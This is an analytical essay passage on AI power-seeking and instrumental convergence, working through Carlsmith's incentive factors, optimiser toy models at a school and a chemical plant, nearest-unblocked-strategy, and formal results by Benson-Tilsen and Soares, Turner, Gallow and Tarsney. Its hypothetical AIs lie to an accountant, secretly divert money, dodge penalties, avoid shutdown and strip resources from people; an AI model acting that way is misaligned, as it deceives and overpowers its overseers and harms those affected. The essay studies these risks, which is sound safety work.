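Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already meet many of the agency and motivation conditions, at least weakly. He expects developers to keep building such agents because people want AI systems that can run a company or carry out a week-long project. He is much less confident that the incentive condition will hold.

To analyse that condition, he reduces the AI's decision to a choice between its best harmful option and its best acceptable one. Besides the chance of success, four factors matter:

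- Satisfaction is how good the best acceptable option is from the AI's point of view.
- Ambition is how much the AI values what it would gain if the harmful option succeeded.
- Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do in order to succeed.
- Failure aversion is how much it dislikes the outcome in which it tries and fails.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has about an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to lie and steal, and then live abroad under a false name. If she likes her job and hates lying, she probably won't try. A colleague with the same password and chance of success, but with large debts and no scruples, might try it.

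### An illustration with numbers

Suppose the school's AI could secretly divert money to rent computers for its own use. The following numbers are invented. Paying the bills as usual is worth 10 to the AI. Successfully diverting the money is worth 30, but the AI would have to lie to the school's accountant, which it dislikes enough to subtract 12. Trying and failing is worth −20. If p is the chance of success, the harmful option is worth

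p × (30 − 12) − (1 − p) × 20 = 38p − 20.

At a 50 per cent chance of success, the harmful option is worth −1, so the AI declines it and pays the bills, which is worth 10. At 99 per cent, the harmful option is worth 17.62, and the AI chooses it. The AI's choice changes at a chance of about 79 per cent, where 38p − 20 = 10.

Now suppose the AI dislikes lying more, so that the means lower the harmful option's value by 25 instead of 12. The option is then worth only 4.75 at a 99 per cent chance of success, so the AI declines. Even if success were certain, the option would be worth 5, still less than 10.

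The next table shows what happens if we change one number at a time.

| Change | Harmful option at 50% | Harmful option at 99% | Does the AI choose it at 99%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 17.62 | Yes |
| The means cost 25 instead of 12 | −7.5 | 4.75 | No |
| Success is worth 20 instead of 30 | −6 | 7.72 | No |
| Paying the bills is worth 18 instead of 10 | −1 | 17.62 | No |
| Failure costs 40 instead of 20 | −11 | 17.42 | Yes |

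The AI's choice depends on both its options and its motives, so knowing only one is not enough to predict it. The same AI declines to divert the money when its chance of success is 50 per cent but diverts it when the chance is 99 per cent. An AI that disliked lying enough would decline even at 99 per cent.

Doubling the loss from failure hardly matters at 99 per cent, because the AI has only a 1 per cent chance of failing. The loss would have to exceed 782 before the AI declined. At 80 per cent, the harmful option is worth 10.4, and raising the loss from 20 to 23 makes the AI decline. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes easy power-seeking, which is very likely to succeed, from power-seeking that has a fair chance of failing. If we know only that an AI "can" seek power, we don't know which kind we face.

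People can influence the same number through option control or motivation control. The school could make success less valuable to the AI by limiting how much it can transfer in a month, which changes its options. The AI's developers could train it to care less about having computers of its own, which changes its motives. To make diverting money less appealing to the AI, the school could arrange that nobody can do it without lying to two people, or the developers could strengthen the AI's aversion to lying. They could also make the acceptable option more attractive. Carlsmith also lists making failure worse for the AI, but he warns that developers should be very careful with this, for both ethical and practical reasons.

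An inhibition may have little effect if the AI has several routes to the same gain. The AI that subtracts 25 for lying to the accountant might find a way to alter the payment records without speaking to anyone, for which it subtracts only 14. With a 99 per cent chance of success, this route is worth 15.64, so the AI takes it. Carlsmith expects that an AI with a very wide range of routes would probably find one that its inhibitions allow. But he suggests that developers with good control over an AI's inhibitions could block most routes with a few broad inhibitions, such as aversions to lying, manipulating people and hacking.

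The chance of success in the formula is the AI's own estimate, which may be wrong. If the AI believes that a transfer has a 99 per cent chance of success, but the bank would stop every one, the AI will try and fail. If it wrongly believes that the bank is watching, it may not attempt a transfer that would have gone through. An inspector needs to know about the bank to judge whether the theft is possible, but she needs to know what the AI believes about the bank to predict whether it would attempt the theft.

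This also makes it harder to separate demands from incentives, which Voudouris and colleagues regard as conceptually independent. For an AI that weighs its chances, anything that makes a theft harder also makes it less attractive, so a tester who strengthens the security may change both whether the AI would succeed and whether it would try. If the AI doesn't try, she can't tell from that alone whether it disapproves of stealing or expects to fail.

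Carlsmith does not assume that an AI calculates expected values, as this arithmetic does, or even that it has consistent preferences. He assumes only that it gives more weight to the outcomes it thinks more likely. Like his framework, the formula counts the means against the harmful option only when the AI succeeds. If the AI would have to tell the same lies before finding out whether the plan had worked, the harmful option would be worth 50p − 32, and the AI would switch to it at 84 per cent instead of 79.

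### Harmful plans without desires

An AI that fails Carlsmith's conditions can still select a harmful plan. Consider a pharmacy program that looks up doses in a table and prints them on labels. One entry has a misplaced decimal point, so the program prints ten times the safe dose for that medicine. The program doesn't compare plans and has no preferences about what happens to patients, but whenever a doctor prescribes that medicine, it prints the dangerous label with probability 1.

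The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) extends the point to a far more capable system, a fictional language model that has no wants of its own and keeps no memory between questions. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model's answer is to buy them online. When he asks for a better way, it writes a short program that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and then run all the code without anyone checking it.

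In the story, the user reads the program and decides not to run it. If he had run it, it might have crashed or placed a dozen orders for paperclips. In the worst case, copies of the model improve the program until it becomes a large, coordinated system that pursues paperclips regardless of the consequences. The model could start this without wanting paperclips or power, because its developers had trained it to give good answers, and a program that tries many ideas at once is a good answer to the question.

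The story is a thought experiment, so we can't use it to estimate how often a real model would produce such a program. Its worst ending also requires a long series of steps to go right and a model with better intuition than any human. But to take the first step, writing the program, the model only has to know that language models can write code and that a program can call a language model. It doesn't need desires to do this, so a lack of desires does not guarantee that a model's answers are safe to act on.

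Something still has to run the program for the harm to occur. If the model can only display text, its user can decline to run it, as he does in the story. If the surrounding software automatically runs whatever the model writes, the model can cause the harm just by writing the program.

One objection is that "choose" misdescribes a system like this. Carlsmith himself notes that a language model may write a decent business plan when asked, without selecting its words by predicting their effects and deciding which effects it prefers. Thorstad remarks that it may not be obvious that AI systems are well modelled as having and optimising for goals. The word could also mislead people about what the system will do next. A man who has chosen to rob a bank will probably look for another way in if the door is locked, but we can't assume that a model which has written a dangerous program will try to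 get somebody to run it. The essay similarly concedes that if an intelligent agent were set on having the code run, the user would find it much harder to refuse.

"Choose", as defined here, means only that the system's selection rule led to a certain policy. The label program chooses the wrong dose in this sense, and patients need to know how likely that is whatever we call it. The essay adds that its model did take consequences into account in one respect, since it worked out what the program would do and how that would answer the question. It calls this "core shards of consequentialism". A system may therefore fall somewhere between comparing the results of its actions and looking up an entry in a table.

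The objection is still right that we should not infer motives from a harmful output alone. Carlsmith's four factors apply only to a system that weighs its options in some way, and whether a system does this affects what people can do about the harm. The school might keep a scheming AI honest by making ordinary work more attractive to it, but the label program will go on printing the wrong dose until somebody corrects the table.

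## Optimisers: why the best alternative decides

To predict what most AI systems would do, somebody has to estimate a probability. For an optimiser, it is enough to compare two scores. Because an optimiser carries out the policy with the highest expected score, it chooses a harmful policy exactly when the best harmful policy scores higher than the best harmless one. Leaving ties aside:

s(H) = 1 if max E[U | π] over H > max E[U | π] over the rest of Π, and s(H) = 0 otherwise.

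Here "max" means the highest expected score in the set, so only the top-scoring policy in each set affects the answer. Similarly, whether a Kenyan wins a marathon depends only on the fastest Kenyan and the fastest runner from anywhere else, however many slower Kenyans compete. An optimiser therefore may or may not choose a harmful policy, whether it has one available or a million.

### One more option at the chemical plant

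With its original ten policies, the plant's optimiser poisons the river, because the best harmful policy yields 130 tonnes a day and the best harmless one yields 110.

Suppose the owners fit a valve that makes policy 130 impossible. The best remaining harmful policy is 101, so the optimiser picks policy 110, which is harmless. It could still poison the river by running policy 101, but it gives that policy a probability of 0. If the valve had blocked policy 101 instead, the optimiser would have kept running policy 130.

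A year later, a supplier offers a new solvent that makes it possible to produce 111 tonnes a day, but the waste would poison the river. The optimiser switches to the solvent.

| Change to the original ten policies | Best harmful policy | Best harmless policy | s(H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 110 | 1 |
| Remove 101 | 130 | 110 | 1 |
| Remove 130 | 101 | 110 | 0 |
| Remove 130, add a harmful policy worth 109 | 109 | 110 | 0 |
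| Remove 130, add a harmful policy worth 111 | 111 | 110 | 1 |
| Remove 130, add a harmful 111 and a harmless 112 | 111 | 112 | 0 |

A single new option can therefore move the probability of harm from 0 to 1, even though the AI's goal and way of deciding have not changed. A year of harmless operation would not have warned the owners, because the AI had no option better than policy 110 during that year. Even an inspector who knew about the solvent might not have foreseen the switch if she could estimate output only to within 5 tonnes, because she could not have told whether policy 110 or policy 111 would produce more.

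### Being useful and being best

Nobody can draw up such a table for an AI that acts in the wider world. The theory of instrumental convergence is an attempt to predict what kind of policy an optimiser would choose without one. Arbital divides the option space into a class of policies, X, and everything outside it. To call X convergent is to claim that, for most goals, with score functions U₁, U₂ and so on, the best policy falls inside X:

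(argmax E[Uₖ | π], over all π in Π) ∈ X.

One highly capable AI might want paperclips, another diamonds, and a third to keep a button pressed for as long as possible. Their best policies would differ in detail, but all three would probably involve moving matter and energy efficiently.

The AI does not need a separate drive towards X. Everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere. That does not mean they enjoy buying tickets or will take any that you offer them. Similarly, a chess program that usually protects its pawns will sacrifice one if that gives it a better chance of winning.

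Arbital also uses plane tickets to show what a claim of convergence has to establish. Suppose you want to go to San Francisco and can buy a ticket from one seller for $20,000 or from another for $400. The $20,000 ticket is better than staying at home, because it would get you there, but you would buy the $400 one. A claim of convergence therefore requires reason to believe that nothing outside X is better, not just that a policy in X is better than doing nothing.

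It is easier to argue that the best policy falls in a broad class than in a narrow one. "Acquire resources" covers so many policies that the best one may well be among them, whereas "mine ore with pickaxes" excludes nearly every other way of getting ore. For energy, Arbital gives the sufficient condition that for every plan, there is a better one that uses one more joule. An AI that wants a button to stay pressed might meet this condition if each extra star's worth of energy made that outcome slightly more likely, for example by raising its probability from 0.999 to 0.9999. An AI would not meet the condition if it could fully achieve its goals with bounded effort and was also penalised for side effects. Arbital acknowledges this exception, but adds that developers would probably have to build such an AI deliberately.

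A known policy can also set a minimum for what an optimiser will achieve. Arbital supposes that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could make 10^55 paperclips by spreading through space and converting all the matter it reached. If nobody opposed it, we should then expect it to make at least 10^55 paperclips. But we should not conclude that it would use this method, because it might know a better one.

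At the plant, an inspector who knew of only policies 101 and 104 could work out that the optimiser would produce at least 104 tonnes, and so rule out policy 101, which yields less. But she could not tell whether the AI would poison the river, because policies 110 and 130 both meet that minimum and only one of them is harmless.

### Two opposite mistakes

An optimiser will choose a harmful policy only if no other policy would help it more, though people sometimes argue as if it were enough for the policy to help. Suppose a shop's owner tells an AI to maximise her profits. Burning down the rival shop across the street might bring in more customers, but it would also bring the police. If a better window display has a higher expected profit, the AI will rearrange the window, even if arson would be more profitable than doing nothing.

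The opposite mistake is to argue that an optimiser will choose a harmless policy because the policy would work. For example, people suggest that a paperclip maximiser would keep humans alive as trading partners, since humans could make paperclips for it, or that it would value human experience as a source of good ideas. Both policies would produce some paperclips, but Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way* argues that the AI could get more by taking humans apart and using the atoms for better paperclip machinery. It also argues that the AI could get more ideas by archiving the contents of human brains and simulating a much larger variety of minds.

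Arbital compares such arguments to those of an employee who wants a pay rise. He tells his boss that higher pay would be good for the company, but when she proposes spending the money on computers, he looks for reasons why computers are overrated, because he began with the conclusion he wanted. An optimiser has no reason to stop at the first harmless policy someone recommends, so Arbital suggests imagining it as a time machine that outputs whatever leads to the most paperclips.

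Arbital's claim that a harmful policy will "generally" do better than a given harmless one depends on which policies are available to the AI, so it is not true of every AI. Both of Arbital's examples assume an AI that can dismantle humanity. An AI that the local police could defeat might get the most paperclips by buying them. At the plant without policy 130, the best policy is harmless, but somebody who predicts this only because policy 110 "would work" is right by luck.

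To avoid both mistakes, we have to compare the best policy on each side, which in practice means the best ones we know. Arbital therefore treats a claim of convergence on X as refuted if somebody finds a policy outside X that beats every known policy inside it. This refutation is provisional, because somebody may later find an even better policy inside X.

### Why blocking harmful policies one by one tends to fail

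If developers block the harmful policy an optimiser ranks highest, it moves to the next best policy, which may be harmful too. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that the replacement will often be very similar to the blocked one. As *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out, the banned behaviour probably scored highly. A slight variation on it is likely to score well for the same reasons.

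Arbital illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. When its programmers make it more intelligent, it starts planning to give people heroin. They subtract 100 from its score for giving people heroin, so it switches to cocaine. When they penalise every prohibited drug, it tries to invent one that is not on the list. After they rule out all mind-altering drugs, it plans to build a separate machine to administer the heroin, then to pay people to do it, and then to run advertisements that persuade people to take it voluntarily.

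The programmers penalise each of these, and the AI goes back to the rubbish. Later, when it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, it notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

Each penalty in the story stops the AI from doing what the programmers penalised. The programmers still fail because they have to anticipate every variation of the behaviour, while the AI gains new options whenever it becomes more intelligent. Its good behaviour between penalties shows only that none of the harmful policies then available to it scored highest.

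The same could happen at the plant. Suppose policy 130 is to empty a waste tank into the river at night. The owners subtract 50 from the AI's score for doing this, which reduces policy 130 to 80. If the AI can pay a haulier to dump the waste upstream, for a net output of 127, it will do that instead. If the owners penalise this too, the AI might leave the tank open before heavy rain, which would score 123. The owners succeed only once they have brought every harmful policy below 110. One penalty is enough for the original ten policies, but if there are thousands of ways to get waste into a river, the owners will probably miss some. A clean process that produced 131 tonnes would beat all the harmful policies, including those the owners had not thought of.

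Arbital gives three preconditions for the problem:

- The AI searches for policies in a way that would find a substitute for a blocked one.
- The options are so varied that nobody can be sure of having described all the substitutes.
- Nobody has given the AI an exact definition of what people value in that setting.

Noughts and crosses fails the second condition. If a player may not use the centre square, we can check the other eight and see that none is equivalent to the centre. Chess has far too many positions to check, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers do not have to keep correcting which final positions it counts as good.

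Because of this problem, Arbital recommends that developers let an AI use only approved kinds of policy, rather than any kind they haven't banned. If the plant's owners approved only the policies that produce 90, 100 and 104 tonnes, the optimiser would produce 104 tonnes, 6 fewer than it could have produced harmlessly. But it couldn't use a newly discovered way to dump waste unless the owners approved it. They would still be relying on having checked the three approved policies correctly.

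A commenter on Arbital's entry objects that developers are unlikely to build an AI that maximises a stated goal minus a list of penalties, because such a design "looks totally doomed". He sees the problem as an argument against giving AI systems explicit goals, and doubts that it will affect more sensible designs. One person replies that the disagreement is about whether advanced AI systems will maximise anything over a rich set of options. If they do not, removing one harmful policy will not necessarily lead them to choose the most similar one. We therefore cannot infer from the happiness story how often the problem will occur in practice.

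### A formal model of taking resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, give a mathematical version of the argument that optimisers acquire resources. They divide the AI's surroundings into separate regions and let the AI act in each of them at every step. Some actions require resources, such as fuel or equipment, and some produce them. The AI's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the final states of the regions:

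U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i. The AI takes whichever feasible strategy leads to the highest total.

The AI is indifferent to a region if the region's state never affects its utility. Whether it leaves such a region alone depends on whether the region offers a "cheap lunch", a series of actions there that returns more resources than it uses. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them.

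Let u be the most utility that the AI could get outside the region without taking anything from it. Suppose there is a cheap lunch that would yield enough for the AI to get more than u outside the region, and that the AI can carry it out alongside its other plans. Then, by the main theorem, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. A strategy that takes nothing gets at most u outside the region, and the region adds the same utility whatever happens inside it, so any strategy that gets more than u outside is better.

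Another theorem covers an AI that cares a little about the region. If the region's state can change the AI's utility by at most Δu, the AI will still take resources whenever they would let it get more than u + Δu elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The AI can burn a digit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose it wants as many 1s as possible in region A, which contains 0000, and is indifferent to region B, which contains 1010. If it leaves B alone, it can get at most two 1s in A, by burning two of A's digits to change the other two. If it burns all four digits of B, it can get four 1s in A, so it burns B.

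Now suppose the AI also values each 1 in B at 0.4. Leaving B alone is worth 2 + 0.8 = 2.8, and burning it is still worth 4, so the AI burns B even though it would prefer B intact, other things being equal.

If people live in region B, the AI harms them without hostility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer writers who expect powerful AI systems to cooperate with people or ignore them. In the model, an AI trades only while trade yields more than taking things by force, so people can reasonably hope for cooperation only while the AI is not much more powerful than humanity. Abundant resources elsewhere do not protect people either. After an AI has covered the asteroid belt with solar panels, it can still gain by covering the Earth, unless doing so would use more resources than it yields.

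The paper describes its theorems as mathematically simple, and most of the disagreement is about whether their assumptions hold. One assumption is that the extra resources are useful, so the theorem does not apply to an AI that can already get its highest possible utility without them. The general theorem guarantees only that the AI takes something from the region. The near-total destruction in the toy world depends on that world's particular rules. The model also places the AI outside its surroundings and assumes that what happens in one region affects another only through the AI's resources, which the paper acknowledges is not entirely realistic.

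### Real systems only approximate optimisers

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also concede that no realistic system could literally maximise expected utility, since this would require near-omniscience. Two experiments suggest that recent language models differ from optimisers in other ways.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models would work harder for outcomes they seemed to prefer. Using the method from *Utility Engineering* (2025), they first asked each model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a utility ranking to its answers. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting.

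They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, framed as competitions, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. A panel of AI judges preferred work done for a highly ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce. The models could have done better, because the judges preferred their work 76.8 per cent of the time when the prompt urged them to try hard. The models did worse work when the promised outcome was plainly harmful, so they were not ignoring the promises altogether, though they may not have believed in the sponsor. A ranking that predicts a model's answers to questions therefore does not establish that the model acts to get the highest-ranked outcome it can.

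In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues gave models the same tasks many times and divided their errors into a consistent part and a part that varied between attempts. A model that steadily pursued the wrong goal would make mostly consistent errors. The varying share grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

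This inference goes well beyond the experiments. The tested models date from 2025. The measure is a share of the errors, so it can rise even when a model makes fewer errors of both kinds. On easy questions, larger models were more consistent than smaller ones. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a model will behave more like an optimiser when it reasons for longer.

An AI that only approximates an optimiser is not necessarily safer. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a language model that has to state its choice in a single token, a word or part of a word, follows a rule that economists call a conditional logit. Options with higher internal scores are more probable, but none is certain. The result concerns choices from a menu and does not extend to long plans, but we can apply a rule of the same form to the plant:

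s(π) is proportional to e^(E[U | π]/T).

The smaller T is, the more closely the rule resembles an optimiser. The table shows the probability that the AI poisons the river.

| Available policies | Optimiser | Logit rule, T = 1 | Logit rule, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100% | Over 99.99% | 78% |
| Without 130 | 0% | 0.01% | 16% |
| Without 130, with a harmful 111 | 100% | 73% | 41% |

With T at 10, the AI is less likely than the optimiser to run policy 130 when it is available. But after the owners remove policy 130, the AI still poisons the river 16 per cent of the time, whereas the optimiser never does. For this AI, the lower-ranked harmful policies matter as well as the best one.

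Even if an AI is not an exact optimiser, comparing the best policies is still informative when the gap between them is wide. Suppose we know only that the AI always gets within 15 tonnes of the highest output available. With all ten policies available, it must produce at least 115 tonnes, and only policy 130 does, so we can predict the harm with certainty. If the owners remove policy 130 and the solvent becomes available, the AI needs to produce only 96 tonnes. Five policies meet that standard, two of them harmful, so we can't tell which it will choose.

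A weaker form of the argument from a known minimum also holds. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent instrumentally efficient, relative to you, if it always does at least as well by its own standards as the best policy you can think of. It need not find the best possible policy. If you know a policy that beats X, you can predict that such an agent won't choose X, unless you have misjudged one of the two policies. An amateur can reason this way about a modern chess program. According to the article, no known agent is efficient in this sense outside very limited domains, so we can't yet assume that an AI acting outside them would avoid a policy just because we can think of a better one.

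An approximate optimiser may also miss its best policy because it has not searched for long enough. Suppose the plant's AI picks the highest-scoring policy it has found. It has not yet found policy 130, so it runs policy 110, and the river stays clean. If the owners give it a faster computer, it may find policy 130 and switch. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect that if a perfect maximiser of expected utility would strip a region of its resources, any sufficiently powerful approximate one very likely would too, once it worked out how.

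## Arguments from what most goals or most plans involve

We need to know an optimiser's goal to compare its best harmful policy with its best harmless one. Nobody knows what goals a future AI will have or which plans it will think of, so some writers instead predict that it would choose a harmful policy on the grounds that most possible goals lead to one, or that most plans that would accomplish its task are harmful.

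The argument about most goals is separate from the argument about most plans. For goals, we imagine a thousand AI systems that each do what best serves a different goal, and count how many seek power. For plans, we imagine a thousand plans for accomplishing a single task, and count how many are dangerous. Either count can be high without the other being high. In a village with one road, most journeys begin on that road wherever people are going, and the road may be safe. Most routes up a cliff may be deadly even though hardly anyone wants to climb it. Turner calls the claim about plans "success-conditioned convergence" to distinguish it from instrumental convergence, which is about goals.

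Neither count predicts an AI's choice unless there is also a reason to think the choice will follow the count. For example, only about one in 70 trillion of the heater's on-off rules would overheat the cabinet, yet a stuck switch produced one of them.

### Three fruits

Turner has such a reason for goals, and he explains it with a robot that chooses a piece of fruit. On its left is a cherry. On its right are an apple and a banana. The robot gives one fruit a value of 10, another 5 and the third 0, but we don't know which is which. There are six possibilities:

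| Cherry | Apple | Banana | Most valued fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Cherry |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Banana |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Banana |

If the robot is an optimiser, it goes right in four of the six cases. Whenever the cherry is best, swapping its value with the apple's makes the apple best, and swapping it with the banana's makes the banana best. Each case in which the robot goes left therefore has two partners in which it goes right, and no two of these left cases share a partner. So whatever three numbers we start with, a fruit on the right is best or tied for best in at least two thirds of the rearrangements. Ties can make the share higher. With values of 10, 10 and 0, there are only three rearrangements, and a fruit on the right ties for best in all of them.

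The robot does not have to be an optimiser. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that it is enough for the selection rule to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing the AI's goal can redirect its choice from the smaller set to the larger one. For the robot, two conditions guarantee this:

1. If two fruits swap values, they also swap their chances of being picked.
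2. The robot is at least as likely to pick from a set of fruits as from any part of that set.

Let u be the robot's values and u′ the same values with the cherry and the apple swapped. Then

p(cherry | u) = p(apple | u′) ≤ p(apple or banana | u′).

The equality follows from the first condition and the inequality from the second. By the same reasoning, p(cherry | u′) = p(apple | u) ≤ p(apple or banana | u). So if the robot probably goes left with values u, it probably goes right with values u′. Swapping the cherry and the banana has the same effect.

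The second condition holds for any rule that gives each fruit a probability, so only the first needs checking. The next table shows how often the robot picks the cherry under several rules, averaged over the six cases.

| Selection rule | Average chance of the cherry | Meets the first condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the most valued fruit | 1/3 | Yes |
| Pick the least valued fruit | 1/3 | Yes |
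| Pick at random among fruits worth at least 5 | 1/3 | Yes |
| Pick each fruit with a probability proportional to its value | 1/3 | Yes |
| Copy a person who takes the cherry nine times in ten | 9/10 | No |
| Always take the cherry | 1 | No |

The third rule is a satisficer's. The logit rule from the chemical plant example, which makes higher-scoring options exponentially more likely to be chosen, also meets the condition. Even a robot that picks the fruit it values least goes to the right two thirds of the time, so the result does not depend on the robot being good at getting what it values. Turner concludes that the risk of an AI maximising too hard is less of a problem than how easily any rule based only on expected scores can be redirected to a different goal.

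The rule that copies a person is different because the robot's own values do not affect what it picks. Turner thinks imitation is much less likely to lead to catastrophe, although an imitator is only as harmless as the person it copies. Imitation also limits what an AI can do. If you cannot do a backflip, it may be hard to get one out of a perfect imitation of you.

### From fruit to power

The imbalance grows with more fruit on the right. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if every goal favouring the smaller set has n different partners that favour the larger one, then at least n times as many rearranged goals favour the larger set as the smaller. Suppose the cherry stands for being switched off, and the fruits on the right stand for a million outcomes an AI could bring about only while running. Then at least a million rearrangements favour staying on for each one that favours being switched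 off.

The theorem is about larger sets of outcomes, which need not involve power. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which Turner and Tadepalli also analyse, the player has five first moves. For an AI that takes whichever first move has the highest reward, at least four times as many rearranged rewards favour "any move except down" as favour "down". The theorem supports a claim about power only if most of the outcomes require the AI to gain or keep power first.

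It also treats all rearrangements of a goal alike, whereas developers do not. Somebody who builds a robot to fetch cherries will not shuffle its values before switching it on. To get from the theorem to the probability of harm, we need a probability for each goal U that the AI might have:

P(harm) = Σ P(U) × s(H | U), over all goals U.

The theorem concerns s(H | U), the probability that an AI with goal U carries out a harmful policy, and leaves P(U) open. Turner acknowledges that someone who knew enough about an AI's goal could rule out most of the rearrangements that favour seeking power. He thinks relying on this would be risky, because much of the difficulty of making AI safe is that people do not foresee what a goal will lead to.

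A further problem with trained systems, as Turner and Tadepalli point out, is that the behaviour developers reward during training need not become the AI's goal. They therefore ask whether changing the reward changes the trained behaviour to match. If a simulated robot learns to run right when rewarded for running right, and left when rewarded for running left, its training can be retargeted in that respect. Testers can check this in simulations. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become easier to retarget as they become more useful. If training cannot yet find the outcomes that require power, it will not produce systems that seek power, however many such outcomes there are.

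### Does having a reason to seek power predict seeking it?

In his statement of instrumental convergence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom claims that certain things, such as resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad, whose bank-robbery example shows how this inference can fail, adds that even its conclusion is too weak to support a prediction of catastrophe. Most people pursue money to some degree, but almost nobody seeks control of the whole world. For a catastrophe, agents would have to seek so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity.

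In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin sets out Bostrom's argument as two premises and a conclusion. An agent has a reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals. Acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal. Therefore almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire them. Sharadin objects that the second premise depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and argues that neither of the main philosophical accounts of promotion supports the premise. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the agent has a reason to acquire resources, and other reasons may outweigh that one.

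### Gallow's random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, therefore asks directly what a rational agent would do. He imagines a superintelligent AI called Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. To represent this ignorance, he gives every way the world could turn out a random number for how much Sia would like it. He makes three assumptions about these numbers:

- We expect the same number for every outcome.
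- A number is as likely to be above that expected value by any given amount as below it.
- Learning how much Sia likes one outcome tells us nothing about how much it likes another.

Sia then maximises expected utility. An outcome includes what Sia did to bring it about, so Sia may care about its own actions as well as their results. For example, an AI that wants to calculate digits of π might dislike taking a break from its calculations to seize more computers.

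Under these assumptions, for any two actions A and B, Sia is as likely to prefer A to B as B to A. If its only options are to seize the computers or leave them alone, each has a 50 per cent chance. With n options, the chance that Sia chooses any particular one is at least 1/2^(n−1), which is 25 per cent for three options and 12.5 per cent for four. We therefore can't rule out a harmful option or predict that Sia would choose it.

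Gallow finds some biases when Sia has three or more options. If the random numbers follow a normal distribution, Sia favours actions that leave less to chance. A gamble's expected utility is an average over several outcomes, so it tends to be closer to the middle than the utility of a single outcome. If one action has a guaranteed outcome and two others each have an even chance of leading to either of two outcomes, Sia would choose the first about 37 per cent of the time and each gamble about 32 per cent. Gallow sees no reason to think that this bias favours acquiring resources or technology, since their effects are often hard to predict.

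Sia also favours choices that lead to more choices. Suppose it is offered a different prize each day for 100 days, and the game ends when it takes one. If nothing else matters to Sia, it will take the first prize only if it likes that one best, so there is a 99 per cent chance that it waits. But this bias is not a bias towards survival, and it can lead Sia to risk death. In another of Gallow's games, Sia may take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. More possible plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so a Sia with random desires will probably choose roulette.

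The third bias is towards Sia keeping its present desires. Suppose Sia can either keep them and later choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will make it choose a. Changing is best only if Sia likes "change and get a" more than both "keep and get a" and "keep and get b". If the values Sia gives these three outcomes come from the same distribution, the chance of this is one in three, so Sia keeps its desires two thirds of the time. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that rationality favours keeping them, arguing that an agent that abandons a goal has not failed to take the means to any goal it still has.

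Gallow warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either. He concludes that there is some truth in instrumental convergence, but that it gives at best weak support to the claim that superintelligent AI would cause a catastrophe by default. His results depend on how an AI's choices are arranged, and he assigns no probabilities to the decisions an AI would actually face.

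### Tarsney's ranking of positions by power

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favourable to instrumental convergence. He also studies an agent that maximises expected utility for a random goal, but he assumes less about how the goal arises. He assumes that swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't make a goal more or less likely, that no kind of goal is ruled out in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He allows that how much the agent likes one outcome may be evidence of how much it likes the others.

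Tarsney holds that a position gives an agent more power if it offers a wider range of lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome, such as a 70 per cent chance of rain and a 30 per cent chance of sun. He compares positions in four ways.

| What the stronger position offers | How often a random agent chooses it over the weaker one |
|---|---|
| All the weaker position's lotteries, and others | More than half the time |
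| All the weaker position's lotteries, with room to improve on each in every direction | Almost certainly |
| The same as the first row, but only after relabelling the outcomes | At least half the time |
| The same as the second row, but only after relabelling the outcomes | More than half the time |

The second result is the strongest. An agent in the stronger position can take whatever option it would have chosen in the weaker one and move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. It would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach the stronger position. Money or computing power might put an agent in such a position if it helped with every goal. Tarsney admits that few real choices resemble this idealised case, because gaining one option usually means giving up another.

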